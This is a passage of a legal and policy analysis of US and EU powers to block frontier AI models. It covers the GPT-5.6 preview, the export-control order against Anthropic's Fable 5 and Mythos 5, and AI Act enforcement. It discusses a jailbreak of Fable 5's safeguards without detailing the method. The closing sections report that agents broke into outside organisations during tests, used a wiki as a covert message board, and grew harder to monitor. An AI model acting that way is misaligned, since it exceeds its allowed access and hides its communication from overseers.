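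Several facts count against Conner's view. The order explicitly disclaims licensing, and OpenAI agreed to the preview and described the arrangement as cooperation. The general launch came 13 days later, well within the 30 days that the order allows for government access alone. A limited release also does not by itself indicate government control, since Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos Preview in April.

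A comparison with drug approval shows where the two sides disagree.

| | New drug | Covered model under the order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company submit it? | Yes | No | No legal duty; OpenAI gave previews for a month |
| What standard applies? | Safety and effectiveness, set by statute | A classified cyber threshold | None published; the framework was unfinished |
| What if the government doesn't respond? | The drug stays off the market | The company can release the model | Unknown; OpenAI kept the preview limited until officials had finished testing |
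| What if the company goes ahead anyway? | Seizure or prosecution | No penalty under the order | Unknown; export controls were available |
| Can the company appeal? | Yes, to the agency and then a court | The order provides no appeal | There was no formal decision to appeal |

The disclaimer and the consent establish that American developers do not legally need a licence. They are much weaker evidence that developers can release models without permission in practice, because a company could consent for fear of what the government would do if it refused. The short delay shows that the restriction was mild, but a quick review can still amount to licensing.

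"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of the GPT-5.6 launch, if the phrase means that the company waited for officials to be satisfied before it sold the model freely. The public evidence does not support applying the phrase to every American release, because it consists mainly of one request and one export-control order. OpenAI did not refuse the government's request, so its launch does not show what would happen to a developer that did. If a developer refused and launched without consequences, that would be strong evidence against Conner, while punishment for refusing would nearly prove him right.

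The informal system gives developers less recourse than a licensing system would. An agency that refuses to approve a drug has to give reasons, and the company can challenge them. OpenAI received a request, so it had no refusal to challenge.

### The law on informal government pressure

The US Supreme Court has ruled that officials can violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, without formally banning anything. *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent a book distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it reminded the distributor in the notices that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done about them. The distributor stopped selling the books. The state argued that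 he had done so voluntarily, but the Court disagreed by eight votes to one.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if the company stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. Officials can criticise speech and try to persuade companies to stop supporting it, but they can't threaten to use government power against a company to punish or suppress the speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official had power over the company, whether the company took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences.

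A developer in OpenAI's position would first have to show that offering the model is speech. The books in *Bantam* were speech, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether a hosted AI model is. The developer would then have to show that a reasonable company would have taken the request as a threat. Lutnick's involvement would help, because his department had the power to restrict the model and had just used it against a competitor. But no public account describes an official mentioning consequences for OpenAI, and Altman called the talks "collaborative". The allegation about Lloyd's was much more specific, and a developer would want similar evidence, such as a message offering to hold off on export controls if the company limited its launch.

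The government's purpose would be another obstacle for the developer. The Rhode Island commission wanted to keep people from reading certain books, whereas officials would say they restricted GPT-5.6 because it might help people break into computers, regardless of the opinions it expressed. The developer would have a stronger case if officials had asked it to change the model's political answers, or if they had restricted the model after the developer criticised the administration but left an equally capable rival model alone.

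The developer would also have to show that the pressure caused the restriction. Altman's "Bad news" post supports this, but the government could cite OpenAI's statement that its own uncertainty about the model justified a phased release. Customers who lost access would find causation even harder to show. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that social media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove them. In *Bantam*, however, publishers sued after their distributor gave in to official pressure, and in *Vullo*, the NRA sued after its insurers did. AI lawsuits are probably also more likely to come from third parties, since a developer needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

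A developer could instead argue that officials exceeded their legal powers, without having to prove that a model is speech. But courts normally review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences, and the government would say that a request has none.

Even a successful plaintiff might get little. In July 2025, when the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the judges ruled that Vullo was immune from damages. Suing federal officials for damages is harder still, because the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to allow such claims for First Amendment retaliation. The main remedy left is a court order to stop the pressure. A developer would have to get one while the pressure was still going on or likely to return, which could be hard when a preview lasts only thirteen days, as OpenAI's did.

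## The export-control order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a legally binding order. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

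### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released both products on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and officials had not objected. A person close to the company went further in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

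That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

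Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. He did not order a shutdown, and Anthropic could lawfully have gone on serving Americans. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to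 Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees, and that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

Anthropic could have applied for licences through the department's online portal. That system suits a manufacturer with a dozen foreign buyers, but Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

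### The return of access

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by 16 June.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June. He wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and left the control on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, because they could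 check a list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the requirement for both models, citing Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). He reserved the right to bring the requirement back if the company failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

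Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls this a "fragile truce". Mythos 5 was available only to government-approved American organisations. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other partners could have it, although the company no longer needed a licence for any of them.

### How an "is informed" letter works

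The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes most of its export controls in the Export Administration Regulations, which companies check to find out whether they need a licence for a given product, customer and destination. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement starts at once, without the public notice and comment period that normally comes before a new regulation.

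BIS has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, they usually concern specific buyers and are often a first step toward public restrictions. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it applied to every foreign buyer.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced these controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). Paragraph (b) lets BIS inform a company individually that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used by, or diverted to, one of those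 services.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. A Russian intelligence officer could also open an account through a front company in Toronto, so a control limited to users in Russia would not cover him. But that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any useful product, and Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using section 744.22 this way.

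Lutnick's other authority was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Dawn cites an export-control expert who believed the department had never used it before. Under § 4817, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president sets up a process in which the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments identify technologies essential to national security. That process must include a period for public comment. The commerce secretary then controls the export of the identified technologies, and the section allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export".

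The last phrase helps the department a great deal, because Congress specifically mentioned letters of this kind. But the interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", the part of the law that sets up the interagency process. The department has not publicly shown that this process identified either model. The department could reply that interim controls would be useless in an emergency if officials had to finish a long consultation first. A court might find that persuasive, though it would have to read "identified" loosely.

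In practice, the department did not have to give Anthropic a hearing or publish its reasons, and the letter was the only formal notice. Lutnick named military-intelligence diversion as the risk but did not give the facts behind it. The public learned the letter's wording because Bloomberg obtained a copy.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa asks Wren, Alder's model from the earlier example, to fix a spreadsheet formula. Wren's weights are on a server in Virginia, and the engineer sends and receives text. If Alder were under the terms Lutnick set for Anthropic, it would need an export licence before letting her do this.

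Nothing has left the country, so the department would have to rely on the deemed-export rule. The rule treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. It does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence. If Alder showed the engineer a secret blueprint for a controlled machine, it would have exported the blueprint to Canada. Whether Alder exported anything by answering her question depends on what it "released", which could be any of three things.

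| What Alder might be releasing | What the engineer gets | Whom a ban would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wren's weights | Nothing | Foreign employees who handle the weights |
| Wren's outputs | A corrected formula | Users whose answers contain controlled information |
| Remote access to Wren | The chance to ask more questions | Every foreign user |

Export law most naturally covers a model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration wrote a rule to control some weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Ordinary users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected the public's access to Fable 5. It would have kept some of Anthropic's foreign researchers away from the model, possibly including people the company needed to repair the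 safeguards.

The department has a better argument about outputs. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that those items could include software for cyberattacks. If an Alder employee emailed a working attack tool to a Russian officer, few people would object to calling that an export, and it's hard to see why it should matter if a model wrote the tool. Alder can't know in advance which of the model's answers will contain such information, so it relies on filters to stop them. A government that distrusts the filters therefore has a reason to restrict access to the model.

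The department could also argue that access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Through distillation, a rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, acquiring some of the original's abilities without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. The department could add that the government already regulates some remote services. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services, although they rest on a different statute.

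The case against the department rests largely on its own past statements. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on customers who use software over the internet without receiving a copy. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied on these opinions to treat remote access as outside export controls, and that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that a release has to reveal the technology, so "theoretical or potential access" does not count. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies this to Fable 5, whose users see neither its weights nor its source code, and calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat their use as a release.

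The Harvard Law Review essay answers the distillation argument with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, answering a prompt shouldn't count as a deemed export just because someone could use the answers to distill the model.

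Distillation also takes a great many questions, so preventing it would be a much better reason to limit accounts that send suspicious numbers of them than to ban the Canadian engineer's single question.

These objections are weaker against the argument about outputs, but that argument doesn't match what Lutnick wrote. He imposed controls on the models themselves, not on particular answers, and he did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone develop or use. A control on outputs that help build attack tools would also have let the engineer use a model to fix her spreadsheet.

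In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreign remote access to American technology that is already subject to export rules. The bill suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about powers an agency may already have.

Lawyers disagree about how weak the order's legal basis was. The day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein wrote that there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The department seems to have had a reasonable argument for controlling dangerous outputs but a poor one for controlling all foreign use. Anthropic might also have invoked an exemption for published software.

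### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, gave the government's account on 13 June. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a jailbreak of the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The government then imposed the control "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

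Anthropic replied on the night of the shutdown that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It had reviewed a demonstration that exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce such code.

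The two accounts agree that the safeguards had a gap and that the government asked Anthropic to act before ordering it to. Anthropic left the models running when the 90 minutes ended at about 2:30 p.m. Sacks called this a refusal. That could be accurate, and so could Anthropic's account that it received no details of the threat and spent the afternoon explaining to officials why the finding was minor.

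The administration and Anthropic disagreed more fundamentally about what a small gap in the safeguards proves. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell below the standard Mythos had set. If the danger comes from the abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards, then a gap is still worrying even if the first person to get through found only what GPT-5.5 could have found, because the next person might get further. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the safeguards to block many harmless requests, so a user could bypass a block without getting near anything dangerous. Testers, including the US government and Britain's AISI, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards before launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly.

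Anthropic has the stronger case about what Amazon's report demonstrated. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with it. Outsiders who had the report could also repeat Anthropic's comparison with other models. The government has published no test results of its own. But Anthropic could not rule out that someone would find a worse jailbreak later, and it had said itself that someone probably would.

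The way the dispute ended suggests that officials accepted imperfect safeguards. In mid-June, the press reported that they were demanding safeguards no one could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic instead delivered a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. Anthropic says the government's own testers at CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its assessment.

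The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. It explains the action against Fable 5 but not against Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to selected partners. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic promptly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. SK Telecom, which some reports named, denied any link with China.

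Concern about who had access to Mythos would explain the letter's reference to foreign military intelligence better than the jailbreak does. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that reporting of a China-linked group gaining access to the model came from a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. Others suspected that the order was retaliation for the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government can determine which motive mattered most, because Lutnick gave no factual reasons that anyone could check.

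### Congress and the courts

Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and set a deadline of 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same abilities, who could restore access, and what Anthropic would have to do to get it back. A licensing statute would normally have answered most of these questions before any company applied.

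Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, addressed some of them at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the order, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

Kessler also confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review, and said none was required. Commerce can issue an "is informed" letter without the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they would have reviewed any export licence application from Anthropic. Kessler's answer describes the usual practice for these letters but doesn't address section 4817's interagency process for identifying technologies, which the four members had specifically asked about.

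Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, employed Canadian developers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June, claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, and asked a judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company argued the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the law on emergency economic powers allow.

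Legion had limited grounds for its challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the general law for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Showing that they judged the evidence badly is not enough. Once access returned, Legion dropped the case before it reached that stage. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court has ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export.

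### What the borrowed power allowed

The government went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. If the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks believed, that speed would have been valuable, because a rulemaking with public comment takes months and attackers could have used the model throughout. Secrecy was also easier to defend before Anthropic blocked the reported technique, when publishing the reasons might have shown attackers where to look. By 30 June Anthropic had blocked it and publicly described its testing, but the department still hadn't published the evidence for its order.

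The order was also far broader than the stated risk. A rule about military intelligence in a handful of countries cut off the Canadian developers and Britain's AISI, which was evaluating the models at the time. It also cut off Americans, whom export law does not restrict, because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Officials wanted Anthropic to repair one flaw but had no power designed for that purpose, so they used one that restricts access by nationality. Anthropic's American employees could lawfully have gone on using both models internally.

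According to Mayer Brown, BIS could act more openly by publishing a temporary control on any model with the technical features that worry officials, once they know what those features are. Other developers would then know where the threshold was. Hoefer notes that CAISI can already test for dangerous abilities, but no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions.

The commitments that ended the dispute show how much leverage the letter gave Lutnick. Anthropic promised to work on release protocols for future models, although neither provision he cited mentions them. He can restore the licence requirement if he decides the company has fallen short of its commitments.

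OpenAI could see that Fable 5 was still offline when it agreed to limit GPT-5.6 on 26 June. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward if it didn't volunteer. The June executive order made its review voluntary, but S&P Global reported Kessler's answer that laboratories have now seen that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of any developer that stays out of the review.

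## Blocking powers in force in the European Union and China

A company can start selling a frontier model in the European Union without prior approval. In China, a company must submit a chatbot to the internet regulator and wait for a filing number before offering it to the public. Both systems rest on published rules written for AI, unlike the export controls that took Fable 5 offline. No American law gives an agency comparable powers, though some bills would. The EU and Chinese systems differ most when officials do nothing, because only the EU lets a company release a model that officials haven't examined.

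### Selling a model in the EU

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of these models, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. They must also assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most do this by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

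None of these duties requires the developer to wait for a response before releasing a model. If Alder notified the Commission about Wren in April, it could launch the model on 1 June even if the Commission had not read the notification.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over the rules on general-purpose models, so a developer doesn't have to deal with 27 national regulators. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website.

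### From an information request to a recall

Four articles of the AI Act contain the Commission's main powers over these models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the developer is complying, or its scientific panel makes a well-supported request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information it has is insufficient, or it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the panel |
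| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate"; for risk reduction, an evaluation must also have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has intentionally or negligently broken the rules or failed to comply with a request under the other three articles |

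An information request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The company's lawyers may reply, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel that can prompt a request has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members can also alert the AI Office to a risk that officials have missed.

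Article 92 lets the EU require the kind of testing that Britain's AISI does by agreement. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The procedure rules that the Commission adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), go much further and let officials demand the model's weights, the machines that host it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer turn off its logs, which AISI has to ask companies to do.

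Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether the two have had a contract in the past twelve months. A developer can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified. These checks make the results more credible but may also make evaluators harder to find, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working for the companies that make them.

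Article 93 of the AI Act contains the power to block. Its strongest measures are withdrawal and recall. The Act's definitions of these terms for AI systems suggest that withdrawal stops a product from reaching new customers, while recall ends its use by existing customers. For a hosted model, withdrawal would close the service to new European users and recall would cut off existing ones. Recalling published weights would not remove copies already downloaded. Neither measure would require the developer to stop serving Americans.

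The European Commission must evaluate a model before it can request safeguards against a systemic risk, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall, as published by the Commission, doesn't mention evaluation. Read literally, the clause would let the Commission request a recall with less evidence than it needs to request safeguards. A court would probably resist that reading, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a recall without any test of the model would be hard to defend as "necessary and appropriate".

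Article 93 also refers to requests rather than orders, but Article 101 makes these requests binding by letting the Commission fine a developer that ignores one. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. If Alder had turnover of €10 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million for keeping Wren on sale. One such fine might not be enough to make Alder comply if Wren earned it €400 million a year in Europe, although the Commission could presumably fine Alder again for continuing to refuse. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that the limit for Google's parent, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion.

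### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office can open a structured dialogue before it requests information, demands access or requests measures. It also holds less formal "technical compliance dialogues", which it began in 2025 and describes as its first tool of choice. It keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue doesn't work.

During a structured dialogue about measures, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can then make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without admitting to breaking the law. For example, Alder might promise to offer Wren's strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers, and the Commission would close the case.

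The Commission can reopen the matter if the developer breaks its commitments or the risk changes significantly, much as the US Commerce Department can with the commitments Anthropic made in June. But the European procedure allows binding commitments only to reduce a systemic risk, and the developer can read in advance what the Commission may do if an agreement fails.

The dialogue still gives officials informal influence. A developer that knows about Article 93 may delay a launch because an official sounds unhappy, and the public would see no formal decision, as with OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6.

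### Stopping a model before its launch

The EU's power to block AI models applies mainly after release, but in an urgent case the procedure rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

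The Commission can use this power only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight. Suppose that on 25 May a whistleblower shows the AI Office that Alder never tested Wren for cyber risk. If officials thought the danger serious enough, they could order Alder to cancel its 1 June launch. If Alder had tested Wren properly but officials disliked the results, they could order this only if they could also argue that Alder had failed to reduce the risk as the Act requires.

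Alder could launch if the Commission did nothing, so this isn't prior approval. But a European developer still can't be certain of reaching the market, even though it needs no approval.

The legal basis for the exception may be weak. The Commission adopted the rules under two provisions of the AI Act, one on how it conducts evaluations and the other on procedures and safeguards in cases that may lead to a fine. Neither obviously authorizes an emergency ban. A developer could argue that the Commission had given itself a power that the European Parliament and the member states never granted. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows restrictions on sale and that the procedure rules only let it act sooner. No EU court has ruled on this.

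### Hearings and courts

A developer facing a fine has the right to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It gets at least 21 days to send up to 50 pages of comments, plus supporting evidence. It can read the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the whole file but can't show it to the developer. By comparison, Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to respond to a threat that officials hadn't described.

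The 21 days apply only to fines. For a withdrawal or recall, an explanatory passage of the AI Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya gives developers the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product safety. Under that regulation, authorities must give exact reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the company afterwards. The EU could therefore shut down a model almost as quickly as the United States did, though it would have to put its reasons in writing.

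The developer then has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It might argue that the Commission lacked the power to make the decision, ignored a required procedure or made a clear error in assessing the evidence. If the decision imposes a fine, the judges can also change the amount, and may raise it. The developer can appeal the General Court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law.

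Suing doesn't automatically put a model back on sale. A judge can suspend the measure while the case continues, but the developer has to show that the matter is urgent and its case is plausible. A final judgment could easily take more than a year, and by then a frontier model may be out of date. The courts review only acts with binding legal effects. A formal request under Article 93 probably qualifies, since ignoring it can lead to a fine, but a hint during a dialogue almost certainly doesn't.

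### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks.

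Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. That number can exaggerate how much safety enforcement was going on. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, links it to questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about security. Virkkunen wanted to know how they would prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission was already in close contact with some developers, so it didn't write to all of them.

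Euractiv reports that if a company ignores one of these requests, the Commission can send a second, and can fine the company only if it fails to answer that one too.

Over the summer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, and one of OpenAI's incidents took place partly in the EU. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Commission wouldn't disclose when the report had arrived.

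On 11 September a reporter asked the Commission what it could do about such incidents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and told the developers to fix their problems. Cornelißen writes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing a legal power, not announcing a plan to use it.

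The Commission sent that letter in October, demanding information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The scientific panel held a special meeting the same day about losing control of models. Both developers had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

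*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. All its formal actions by then fell under Article 91, so it had not restricted either company's models, and there is no public record of it restricting, withdrawing or recalling anyone else's.

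Four months is a short time for a European regulator, so the lack of restrictions so far doesn't mean that the Commission will never impose one. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under another EU technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, and didn't fine the company until December 2025. Still, the Commission has so far used only the mildest parts of its blocking power, even after the summer's incidents, which shows that a regulator can have such a power without using it fully.

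A staff shortage may be one reason for the slow start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe reported earlier in the year that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The research group Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The Commission has some help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by 10 September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

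Staff numbers would matter much more under prior approval. A regulator with withdrawal powers can spend months on two companies while the others keep selling. If every new model and major update needed approval, Europeans would have to wait for those 36 people to review each one.

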